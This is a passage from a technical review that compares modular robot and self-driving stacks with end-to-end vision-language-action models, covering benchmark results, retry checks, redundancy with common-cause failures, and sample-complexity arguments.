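| Without deleting old points | 67.8% |
| Without the OWL-v2 check | 59.2% |
| With a language model choosing among the three best images | 74.5% |
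| People doing the same task | 81.9% |

The check added 11.4 points, while deleting old points added only 2.8. Some of the check's benefit comes from correctly reporting that an object is absent, which saves the robot a trip but doesn't help it fetch anything.

In two real apartments, DynaMem completed 9 of 17 tasks. Four of the eight failures happened during navigation, three during grasping and one while putting the object down. In two of the navigation failures, the robot found the object but parked in a bad position, so a better memory would not have prevented them.

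### Checking the result and trying again

DynaMem checks whether the robot has found the right object but not whether it has picked it up. In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) added a check on whether the robot had done its job. They used five narrow models, each trained for one job: opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, picking up tissues, picking up paper bags, or standing fallen bottles upright. Unlike OK-Robot's builders, they trained the models themselves, on roughly 1,000 demonstrations for most jobs. People recorded these in about 40 places per job with a cheap hand-held gripper and an iPhone.

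After each attempt, GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, receives every second image from the robot's camera and judges whether the job is done. If it isn't, the robot returns its arm to the starting position and tries again, up to ten times. In 25 places that were not in the training data, retrying raised the success rate from 74.4% to 90%. Successful jobs took 1.31 attempts on average, so the retries added little time.

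The checker mistook a failure for a success in 4.8% of cases, and these cases made up about half of all remaining failures. Such mistakes would be especially troublesome in a longer chain of steps, because the robot would continue as if the drawer were open.

The 90% can't be compared with OK-Robot's 58.5% for the whole task, because here the robot started each attempt already facing the drawer or bottle. OK-Robot's 71% for grasping is a closer comparison. Checking and retrying removed about three-fifths of the failures in these five jobs. If it did the same for OK-Robot's grasps, they would succeed about 89% of the time, and the whole task would succeed about 73% of the time.

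That estimate is probably too optimistic. A second attempt can help if the arm was slightly misaligned, but not if the problem is a transparent glass or a high counter. Etukuru and colleagues also assume that a failed attempt leaves the scene much as it was. That is true of a drawer that didn't open, but a bottle that the gripper knocked off the table may have rolled under the couch.

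## General robot models tested against narrow ones

OK-Robot fetched objects using five ready-made models and a lot of code, and it completed 58.5% of its attempts. A vision-language-action model does the same kind of work with one general network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm and wheel movements. The most careful comparison of general and narrow robot models so far comes from Toyota Research Institute. In it, general models did better than narrow ones after engineers trained them further on a single task, but not without that extra training.

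### From an instruction to a movement

The company Physical Intelligence built π0.5 for wheeled robots with two arms. The company started from a vision-language model with about two billion parameters and added a smaller network, the action expert, that generates movement (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*).

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink. From four camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the command, the model first writes a short phrase for the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses that phrase, three of the images and the joint positions to generate the movement. If $o$ stands for the images and joint positions, $c$ for the command, $s$ for the subtask and $a$ for the movement, then

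$$P(a, s \mid o, c) = P(s \mid o, c) \times P(a \mid o, s)$$

The last term doesn't include the command $c$, so the phrase is an interface inside the model, and anything it leaves out of the command can't affect the movement. If the user adds that the plate is cracked, the phrase "pick up the plate" omits that warning. The model still uses the images in its second step, so it loses less information than a stack that passes on only boxes and labels.

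The action expert uses a method called flow matching. A network that learned the average of its examples would have trouble with this job. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path would hit the cup. Flow matching starts from random numbers instead and turns them into one complete movement. In training, the program takes a recorded movement $a$, draws random noise $\omega$ and mixes the two:

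$$x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement), and the network learns to predict the difference $\omega - a$ from the mixture. If a recorded gripper height is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the mixture at $\tau = 0.3$ is 0.10, and the network should predict −1.0. On the robot there is no recorded movement to mix in, so the model starts from noise and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference at each of ten steps. With perfect predictions, −0.2 becomes −0.1, then 0, and finally 0.8. Different starting noise can lead to the path on the left or the one on the right.

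In each round, π0.5 produces 50 commands for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, covering one second of movement. Simple controllers carry them out. π0.5 has no route planner or collision check, so it has to learn the safe distances that OK-Robot's programmers wrote into their code.

### π0.5 in homes it had never seen

Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. These supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from fixed robot arms in other homes, laboratory robots, and captioned photographs and questions about images from the web. People also labelled the subtasks in the recordings. For the second stage, they talked a robot through chores one phrase at a time to teach the model which phrase should come next.

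Black and colleagues then tested the model in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put objects in drawers, dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets, with ten trials per task in each home, and the researchers report consistent success. They gave points for each completed step, whereas OK-Robot got credit only for finished tasks. A robot that picks up an object, opens the drawer and puts the object inside, but leaves the drawer open, gets three points out of four.

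The researchers varied the number of places in the mobile robots' training data from 3 to 104 and tested the resulting models in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of places, and the model trained on 104 did about as well as a version trained on recordings from the test homes. Both versions needed the other training data, without which even a model trained in the test homes did significantly worse. Recordings from other kinds of robot mattered most for the chores, while web data helped the robot pick out unfamiliar kinds of object, such as a funnel or safety goggles.

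Another test kept the second step of π0.5 and changed the source of the subtask phrases. The model's own phrases gave the best results, ahead of those from a human expert. The worst results came from phrases by OpenAI's GPT-4, which was given a description of the task and a list of common phrases. GPT-4 had broader general knowledge than π0.5 but had never been trained on robot data. Black and colleagues suggest that π0.5 had learned to choose subtasks that its own movements could complete. This is another case of entanglement, which makes the planner hard to replace even though the interface is plain English.

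The model still failed on unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. Its short memory also limited its performance on tasks that require remembering where something is in another room.

The other complete models in these tests were earlier or altered versions of the same general model. These comparisons show which training data helped, but not whether a narrow model would have done better at any one chore.

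### Toyota's blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, compares general and single-task models on two robot arms at a table. The models had the same network design but were trained differently. A single-task model learned one task from its own demonstrations. A general model, called a large behavior model, learned from about 1,700 hours of recordings, which included more than 500 of the institute's own tasks as well as public data. A fine-tuned model began as the general model and then trained on one task, using the same demonstrations as the single-task model.

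The operators didn't know which model was controlling the robot, and trials of the different models were mixed in random order. Before each attempt, the operator laid a picture of the intended scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Each model got 50 attempts per task on the real robot in each set of conditions, and usually 200 in simulation. The trials totaled about 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the real-robot records and disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases.

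The tests needed many attempts because chance has a big effect on small samples. When success rates are near 50%, 50 attempts per model can reliably reveal a difference of roughly 20 percentage points, but with ten attempts per model the difference has to be about 44 points. The Toyota researchers warn that many robotics papers may therefore be measuring noise.

The table shows the number of tasks in which the fine-tuned model had a higher success rate than the single-task model, at 95% confidence. "Familiar" tasks were part of the general training. In the changed conditions, the simulator had different lighting, colours, textures and camera positions.

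| Tasks | Conditions | Fine-tuned model clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, real robot | Usual | 2 of 3 |
| Familiar, simulation | Usual | 3 of 16 |
| Familiar, simulation | Changed | 10 of 16 |
| New and short, simulation | Usual | 2 of 3 |
| New and short, simulation | Changed | 3 of 3 |
| New and long, real robot | Usual | 2 of 5 |
| New and long, simulation | Usual | 3 of 5 |
| New and long, simulation | Changed | 1 of 5 |

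For most familiar tasks in the usual conditions, 200 attempts didn't show a clear difference between the two models. General training helped much more when the conditions changed. Both models often failed at the long new tasks, which were so hard that success rates could differ little. One task was to core an apple, take a knife from its sheath, slice the apple, and wipe and sheathe the knife. When the researchers gave credit for each completed step, the fine-tuned model was clearly better in four of the five long tasks on the real robot.

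The fine-tuned general model also needed less data. Across the long simulated tasks, it matched the single-task model with less than 30% of the demonstrations. In one real task, setting a breakfast table, the single-task model never finished, and a fine-tuned model trained on 15% of the demonstrations got clearly further than the single-task model did with all of them. The researchers estimated that fine-tuning reduces the data needed by a factor of three to five overall, so a task that takes 300 demonstrations from scratch would take 60 to 100. Someone must first collect the 1,700 hours of training data, so this reduction is most useful to a laboratory or company that keeps adding tasks.

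### When general training did not help

Each fine-tuned copy of the general model specialises in one task, so it is a narrow model when it runs. The general model without fine-tuning is closer to what people mean by one model for everything, but it did not outperform single-task models overall. In eight comparisons on the real robot, it was clearly worse in three and indistinguishable in five. In simulation under the usual conditions, it was better in three of 16 tasks and worse in four. Under changed conditions, it was better in four and worse in two.

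The general model still roughly matched the single-task models in simulation, with one network doing the work of many. Language was part of its trouble, because a general model has to identify the task from the instruction, whereas a single-task model has only one task to perform. The Toyota researchers think their model's small language component made it unreliable at this, and they saw early signs that larger models do better. After the trials, they also found that a programming error had scaled some of the general training data wrongly. A smaller repeat in simulation suggested that the error had harmed the model's performance little under the usual conditions but more under changed ones.

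Fine-tuning sometimes backfired too. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 attempts, well below both other models. In 89 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. One possible cause is that some recordings in the general training data began with the robot standing still. The researchers had found that such recordings could make a model slow to start moving, although they removed them before fine-tuning on simulated tasks.

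The study's confidence levels do not account for chance in training. A second training run on the same data could produce a somewhat better or worse model, and more attempts would not remove this limit.

### Moved cameras, shifted arms and new wording

Many general models score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that these scores largely reflect memorised links between training scenes and movements rather than an understanding of the instructions. A model trained on hundreds of examples with a bowl in the same place can reach for that place without detecting where the bowl is.

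*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests this by changing one thing at a time. The table gives average success rates for OpenVLA, an open general model, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Starting position of the arm | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
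| Noise in the images | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Arrangement of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes | 15.6% | 69.6% |

The newer model performed well with new backgrounds and lighting but failed two times out of three when the arm started in a different position. That change would hardly affect a conventional motion planner, which calculates a path from wherever the arm is. A change in camera position could cause problems for either design, as it did for OK-Robot's vertical grasps.

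The score for new wording is hard to interpret if each scene in a test goes with only one task, because a model that ignores the instruction will still do the right thing. Better tests require the model to follow the instruction. Black and colleagues put five objects in front of π0.5, asked for one of them, and placed that one farthest away, so that a robot that couldn't follow the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. Toyota's researchers designed simulated breakfast tasks that all start from similar-looking scenes.

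Scores on LIBERO-Plus rose quickly. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported 87.8% for a new world action model, which also learns to predict how the scene will change, and 85.7% for π0.5. The new model scored 96.2% with changed arm positions, the change on which OpenVLA-OFT had done worst. It scored 98.2% without any changes, so the changes together still raised its failure rate from about 2% to 12%. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the objects remained difficult.

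A model can score well in changed scenes because it is robust or because it was more skilled to begin with. A model that falls from 98% to 88% still scores higher than one that falls from 80% to 78%, but it has lost more. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) therefore compares each model's score in changed scenes with its own score in unchanged ones, using the same test software for all models.

### Fifty household jobs

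LIBERO's tasks take place at a table. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated robot with two arms and wheels has to complete whole household jobs, such as cooking a hot dog. The 2025 challenge had 50 jobs, which took human operators an average of 6.6 minutes each. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry and lists the top five teams' results on starting positions that the organisers had kept secret. The partial score is the average share of a job's goals that the robot achieved.

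| Team | Partial score | Jobs fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| Comet (NVIDIA Research) | 25.1% | 11.4% |
| SimpleAI Robot | 15.9% | 10.8% |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| Embodied Intelligence | 9.5% | 5.2% |

The winner succeeded in 62 of 500 attempts, ten at each job, and the runner-up in 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both teams built on π0.5.

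All 50 jobs were in the training data, and only the positions of the objects and the robot were new. The winning team therefore replaced the written instruction with a learned code for each job, so their model could not attempt a new job without more training. The team also divided the jobs among four separately trained copies of the model, mainly to save time before the deadline.

Larchenko and colleagues sorted the failures in 15 of the jobs by cause. About a third happened because the robot picked things up or let them go clumsily. Other common causes were doing steps in the wrong order, stopping too soon, and behaving oddly in positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. The robot also sometimes fell backward when squatting to pick something up. The series rule applies to a single network too, so a job with eight steps, each independently 90% reliable, succeeds 43% of the time whether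 one model carries out the steps or eight do.

The winning entry also contained glue code. When the robot holds a radio, the images look almost the same just after it picks the radio up and just before it puts it back, so the team had the model estimate which stage of the job the robot had reached. Single estimates were unreliable, so code moved on to the next stage only when two of the last three estimates agreed, and went back a stage only when all three did. This resembles the tracker that corrects traffic-light colours in Apollo.

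Another rule dealt with grasps that closed on empty air. The demonstrations contained almost no recoveries from this, and the model tended to get stuck with its gripper shut. The code opened the gripper if it was closed at a stage where it had never been closed in the demonstrations. In a test on 13 jobs, with three attempts each, this rule multiplied the partial score by 2.2.

The team also saw some benefits of general training. Models trained on one job never recovered from mistakes, but the same design trained on all 50 sometimes picked up objects it had dropped. On some jobs, however, the general model did worse than a narrow one. Extra training on one or two jobs clearly helped early on, but by the later stages the general model did as well without it. These were informal observations from a competition, without trials as careful as Toyota's, but they suggest that the value of fine-tuning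 depends on how thoroughly the general model has already trained.

### A hundred jobs in 2026

The 2026 challenge doubled the number of jobs to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues entered again and came ninth, this time using one model for every job, still based on π0.5 (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026). The model's partial score on the previous year's 50 jobs was 37.1%, up from 26.0%. Across all 100 jobs it scored 39.2%, with at least 75% on 13 jobs and zero on eight. These figures are the team's own, because the organisers retested only the top entries.

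The team had thought its 2025 model needed more training and spent most of its effort on that. *What Actually Matters?* (Hammele, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar score of 39% with a model based on the 2025 winner. Its tests on all 100 jobs showed that earlier suggestions for running such models and collecting their data did not work equally well across new jobs. A technique that doubles the score on 13 jobs may therefore help much less on 100.

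π0.5 remained a common starting point more than a year after its release, but it had competition. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes a world action model that took second place.

### A planner above a controller

Many general robot models are made of separate parts connected together. In π0.5, a large vision-language network passes learned features to a small action expert, layer by layer. According to Larchenko and colleagues, NVIDIA's GR00T passes on features from the last layer only, while their own model uses a learned mixture of all the layers. Waymo's car also has two parts, one fast and one slow. In all these designs, training can adjust the parts on both sides of the connection.

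Other robots add a separate general model to the narrow ones and give it a readable interface. Larchenko and colleagues tried two versions of this in 2026. In the first, their learned model controlled the robot while GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, checked the camera images once a second. If the robot made no progress, Sol wrote what should happen next, and GPT-6 Astra took over for at most 900 commands, or 30 seconds, before control returned to the learned model.

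The team found no gain that it could credit to this arrangement. On one job, two runs averaged 67%, compared with 17% for the learned model alone, but Astra never took over in one of those runs. On two jobs that required attaching parts, such as a camera to a tripod, all eight attempts scored zero. Astra could move the robot out of a bad position, but it then handed control back to a model that couldn't do the precise step. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* mentions a related problem from another team's work, in which the robot sometimes finished one skill in a position from which it couldn't start the next.

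In the second version, Astra controlled the robot for the whole job. It looked at the images, measured positions from the depth readings, and sent one goal at a time, such as where to put the gripper, how far to open it, or how to move the base. A hand-written controller turned each goal into joint movements 30 times a second and reported the result. Astra had practised each job in the simulator, where it could save a scene, retry a difficult step, study human demonstrations and write notes for later. On 14 jobs, this version scored 63.9%, against 10.8% for the learned model.

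This system is a stack in which a general model directs ordinary control code. The team says changing the tools mattered more than rewording Astra's instructions. When the tools estimated positions from the images alone, grasps missed by centimetres. Adding depth readings fixed this, but the simulator's readings were accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre. Real depth cameras are far less accurate, as the modular robot's failures in the six homes showed.

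The simulation also paused while Astra computed its next action, whereas food in a real pan would keep cooking. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the robot's movements alone would have taken, and cost tens of dollars. The team had practised 27 jobs and picked these 14 because Astra had done better in trials or because the learned model scored near zero, so the gap on an average job would be smaller. The team's submission to the challenge, which included about three-quarters of Astra's attempts, had a partial score of 44.6% and completed 27.3% of jobs.

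*RoboHarness* (2026) tested a similar idea with a different language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on jobs from the 2025 challenge. It scored 87% at picking up rubbish, ahead of the 2025 winner's 67% and Comet's 77%. It scored 40% at turning on a radio, behind the winner's 60% and Comet's 100%. Each of its scores comes from five attempts, so one more or one fewer success with the radio would change that score by 20 points. A person wrote separate instructions for each job.

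### Which comparisons are fair

A fair test of two designs gives them the same robot, tasks, training data and number of attempts.

| Comparison | Robot and tasks | Training data | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's fine-tuned and single-task models | Same | Same demonstrations of the task; only one had the 1,700 hours | 50 each per task on real robots |
| π0.5 with its own subtasks and with GPT-4's | Same | Only π0.5 had robot data | About 40 each |
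| Top teams in BEHAVIOR 2025 | Same | Same official demonstrations; other training differed | 500 each |
| Astra and the learned model | Same, but the team picked jobs that suited Astra | Astra practised each job and had depth readings | 10 each per job |

Toyota's comparison is the fairest of these, since the study set out to test the effect of the extra 1,700 hours. But its narrow models were single networks that each did a whole task, and it did not include a stack like OK-Robot. OK-Robot and π0.5 ran on different robots, in different homes and under different scoring rules, so we can't tell from their results which approach is better at fetching a bottle of shampoo.

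Scores from different test sets may not be comparable, even when they come from the same team. *Openpi Comet* (2025) reports a partial score of 34.5% on a validation set, but Comet's official score on the secret starting positions was 25.1%. Galaxea's G0.5, another general model, has a published score of 31.4% on the 2025 validation set, which is not enough to rank it above the competition's winner.

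Giving both models the same starting scenes makes each attempt more informative, because an unusually easy or hard scene affects both equally. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) did this with 1,506 tasks from LIBERO-Plus, applying a new training method to two base models. When the camera moved, one base model trained with the new method succeeded in 71 tasks where its ordinary version failed, and failed in nine where the ordinary version succeeded. For the other base model, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no real difference.

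## How failures differ between a stack and a single model

Few of the cases show which design fails less often, because the machines, tasks and training data differed too much. The cases are more useful for seeing how each design fails. The table compares a stack of separately trained components with one general network. Jointly trained stacks such as Waymo's fall between the two.

| Question | Stack of narrow models | Single general model |
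|---|---|---|
| How does an error spread? | From one component to those downstream | Through shared weights, sometimes to every skill |
| Can engineers locate the fault? | Usually, if the components exchange readable outputs | Rarely, though extra outputs can give clues |
| Does the machine notice a failure? | Only if someone added a check | Only if it learned to, or someone added a check |
| What can an update break? | Anything downstream of the change | Any skill |
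| What happens in an unfamiliar situation? | A rule written for other situations may apply | The network still produces a movement, sensible or not |

### How errors spread, and what updates break

Published views on how errors spread in a stack seem to conflict. Kapse warns that a misread traffic light can lead to a wrong path and then a collision. But Li, Zenkri and colleagues (2024), in *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*, say one benefit of strict modularity is that errors stay inside the component where they arise.

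A stack of separate programs can contain some errors but pass others on. If the program that detects traffic lights crashes, the other programs can keep running, and engineers know which one to repair. If it reports green when the light is red, the report is still in the correct format, so nothing about it would make the planner reject it. For example, after one component of Cruise's car wrongly recorded a side impact, the rest of the software responded as it was designed to after a side impact.

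A single network has no such messages, but its skills share weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Training for one skill can therefore damage another, as in Tesla's HydraNets. A weakness in the shared part can also affect every skill at once. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, OpenVLA's success rate fell to 0.8% after the camera moved. A moved camera would also disrupt the detectors in a stack, but a planner that works from joint angles could still move the arm correctly.

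A stack's readable outputs make a fault easier to locate. The NTSB could show that Uber's software discarded the woman's movement history when her label changed. When a Tesla runs a red light, outsiders can't tell whether the network missed the light or detected it and drove on. Even in a stack, engineers can look in the wrong place. The designers of the captioning system expected its visual detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more.

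When engineers update part of a stack, they can list the components that use the changed output, though the list may be longer than they expect. For example, Waymo's new prediction method disrupted an older feature, and Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses. After retraining a single network, engineers have to retest every skill because any of the shared weights may have changed.

Li and colleagues argue that modularity protects a robot from programmers' mistakes but not from changes in its surroundings. They suggest "active" links between components, which adjust the information they pass to suit the current state of the components at both ends. Their robot arm opened lockboxes, mechanical puzzles whose parts block one another. The puzzle often extends beyond the camera's view, so the robot has to move its camera before it can plan. According to the paper, adding these links made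 the robot more robust in simulation and in reality, without substantial changes to the components. They think end-to-end training might eventually find such links by itself.

### Noticing a failure and trying again

Neither a stack nor a single model automatically detects its own failures. OK-Robot, a stack, could carry an empty gripper across a room, and the general model that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tended to get stuck after closing its gripper without grasping anything. In both cases the remedy is to check for the failure and try again.

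Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot notices a share $d$ of its failures. With one retry, the probability of success is

$$P = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

At $p = 0.8$ with one retry, a robot that detects every failure succeeds 96% of the time, compared with 88% for one that detects half. More retries hardly help the second robot, because it stops as soon as it misses a failure. Even with unlimited attempts, its success rate would be only $0.8 / (1 - 0.2 \times 0.5)$, or about 89%. A team with such a robot should improve the check before allowing more attempts.

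The formula assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose instead that the robot still succeeds 80% of the time overall but can never grasp the tenth of objects that are transparent. With one retry and a perfect check, it reaches 89%, not 96%, because half of its first failures are on transparent objects and will happen again.

### When the backup fails too

Engineers can also protect a machine by giving it two channels, each able to do the job alone. A car might have one pedestrian detector that uses the camera and another that uses lidar, and brake if either detects someone. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss one pedestrian in a million.

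Common-cause failures, such as those an outdated map could produce in Apollo, make that figure too optimistic. If a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other channel, then

$$P_{\text{both}} = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term covers the shared causes and the second covers coincidences. With $p$ at one in 1,000:

| Share of failures with a common cause ($\beta$) | Both channels fail |
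|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the backup is a hundred times less useful than it would be if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would barely change the result. Making each channel ten times as reliable would cut joint failures by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a hundred expected with independent channels.

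According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), this "beta factor" is still the default way to model common-cause failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. Well-designed redundant equipment typically has a $\beta$ of 1% to 10%. It is higher when the channels share their design, maintenance or surroundings, and two detectors on one car share at least the weather.

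Independent teams don't guarantee independent failures either. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed 200 tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

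Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes came from hard parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so a shared teacher can't explain the result. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one application and that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

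Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs, written by various models in three programming languages, and found 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. They traced many of these to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, though the average would have fallen below one if failures had been independent.

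Those programs contained ordinary code, but learned models show the same tendency. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or photographs. They measured the correlation $\rho$ between the two networks' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that both always fail together. For two networks with the same small failure rate,

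$$P_{\text{both}} \approx \rho p + p^2$$

so $\rho$ plays much the same role as $\beta$. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 for networks trained on the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 for networks trained on separate ones. Giving the networks different designs made almost no difference.

Networks trained on separate images of letters each misclassified about 10% of letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1% of letters, but the measured correlation implies more than 6%. Errors were rare on the images that the networks classified most confidently, but they were almost always shared. A confidence cut-off would not catch those errors, although some may be due to wrong labels in the test data.

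An extra training penalty could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then got worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, though the networks were still far from independent. These were small classifiers on simple data, so the exact figures don't apply to cars.

Physically different sensors are probably the best available defence against shared weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that they can reduce these weaknesses but not remove them. It also describes a problem that better sensors would not solve. On a slippery road, a car may steer and brake badly at the same time, so a plan to brake whenever steering fails offers little protection.

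Faults in the software between the sensors and the detectors are harder to notice. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a frozen image or a wrong calibration can corrupt the combined result while each sensor appears healthy. For example, if the software has the wrong angle between the camera and the lidar, it can place the same pedestrian in two spots even though both sensors work perfectly.

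A stack gains from redundancy only where its channels differ. Two detectors that share a camera, a map or a pretrained vision network may fail together. A single network can combine several sensors, but it is still one channel, and running a second copy of it protects only against hardware failure.

### Does end-to-end learning need more data?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made a well-known argument for stacks in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They claimed that an end-to-end system can need exponentially more training examples than one built from meaningful parts. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

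In the argument, a system is allowed to fail on at most a share $\epsilon$ of examples. If it actually fails twice as often, the first failure will appear after $1/(2\epsilon)$ examples on average. With far fewer examples, nobody can tell it from an acceptable system. If the allowed failure rate is one in a billion, it takes hundreds of millions of examples just to check the finished system.

Dividing the task can make the check cheaper. Suppose the car will hit another vehicle only if the vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it. Then

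$$P(\text{danger and miss}) = P(\text{danger}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{danger}) \le P(\text{danger}) \times P(\text{miss})$$

If one image in 1,000 contains a dangerously placed vehicle and the detector misses one vehicle in 10,000, it will miss a dangerously placed vehicle in at most one image in 10 million. Engineers can measure the first two rates with tens of thousands of examples instead of the tens of millions needed to measure the combined rate directly. The calculation assumes that vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others.

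Each further condition for a crash, such as a radar detector missing the same vehicle as a camera detector, multiplies the bound by another small factor. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow for slight dependence between conditions by multiplying each factor by a constant $c$. With three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. The exponential advantage comes from this multiplication, since each new condition shrinks the bound but requires only a modest amount of new data.

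Near-independence is the weakest assumption, for the reasons above. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a later Mobileye paper, defends it by arguing that different sensors make different types of error. In heavy rain or snow, a camera may miss a real object while a lidar reports one that isn't there. That is plausible for weather, but a wrong calibration could still mislead the software that combines their data.

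The assumption about dangerous vehicles is also doubtful. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reason that such vehicles are close, and that rare types are more likely to be at the roadside than straight ahead. This will often be true, but the pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix was dangerous because it stuck out into their lane at an odd angle, which also made its movement hard to predict. An object may also become easy to detect only when it is too late for the car to stop.

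The proof for the full system adds the failure rates of all the sub-modules to a term for failures that happen even though every sub-module worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that this term is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But the term also includes failures that arise between parts that each work as intended. Cruise's software failed in this way when no part of it accounted for the consequences of a collision between the woman and the Nissan.

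The proof also covers only the data needed to validate a system. The paper states without proof that training an end-to-end system is likely to need several orders of magnitude more.

Later theory gives that claim some support, though in a different setting. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies programs that reach an answer by repeating a learned step many times, as language models do when they reason in writing. If the training examples show every intermediate step, the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. If they show only the final answer, it can grow in proportion to the number of steps, but not exponentially. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) gives an extreme counterexample in which the final answer follows the same rule whatever the intermediate steps are, so learning the answer takes no examples,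 while learning the steps can take arbitrarily many.

A single network doesn't have to learn a whole task from complete recordings of it, because large-scale pretraining can give it useful features from other data. Mobile robots doing housework supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of π0.5's training. Toyota's fine-tuned model matched a single-task model on long simulated tasks using less than 30% of the demonstrations. End-to-end examples can also take less work to label, because a recording of a human driver already contains the right action, whereas someone may have to draw boxes by hand to train a detector.

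Pretraining has largely answered the claim about training data for a new task, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed for validation. A pretrained network allowed only one failure in a billion miles needs as many test miles as any other network held to that limit. Engineers could still use Mobileye's shortcut on a jointly trained stack with separate sensor channels and readable outputs, but not on a classic stack in which everything depends on one camera.

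### Can engineers approve the parts separately?

In a modular system, an agreed interface guarantees only that a new model's output will have the right format. In *Fixes That Fail*, a depth model with a better score made the detectors that used it worse, even after retraining. This result casts doubt on Kapse's claim that engineers can replace a perception model without validating the full pipeline again. Skipping that validation would be a great advantage for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

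The claim appears in a 2026 review that compares modular and end-to-end driving systems and contains no new driving tests. It offers twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing a design, such as whether the law requires traceable decisions and whether the car's computer has little spare power. Each "yes" adds a point to one or two designs. Kapse applied the questions to ten published systems and reports that they led to the right design for seven.

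Only four of the method's seven matches out of ten were exact. The other three were end-to-end systems for which it recommended a hybrid, and none of the six end-to-end systems in the test was an exact match. The scoring makes a purely end-to-end recommendation almost impossible, because seven questions can give a point to modular designs and six to hybrids, but only one can favour learning by imitation and one learning by trial and error. The questions may help a team think about its needs, but the seven out of ten is not evidence that the method picks the safer design.

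Component tests are still useful. They can show that a detector finds 99% of pedestrians under stated conditions or that an update hasn't brought back an old mistake. They are also much cheaper than test driving and can include rare scenes that a test car might not encounter for years.

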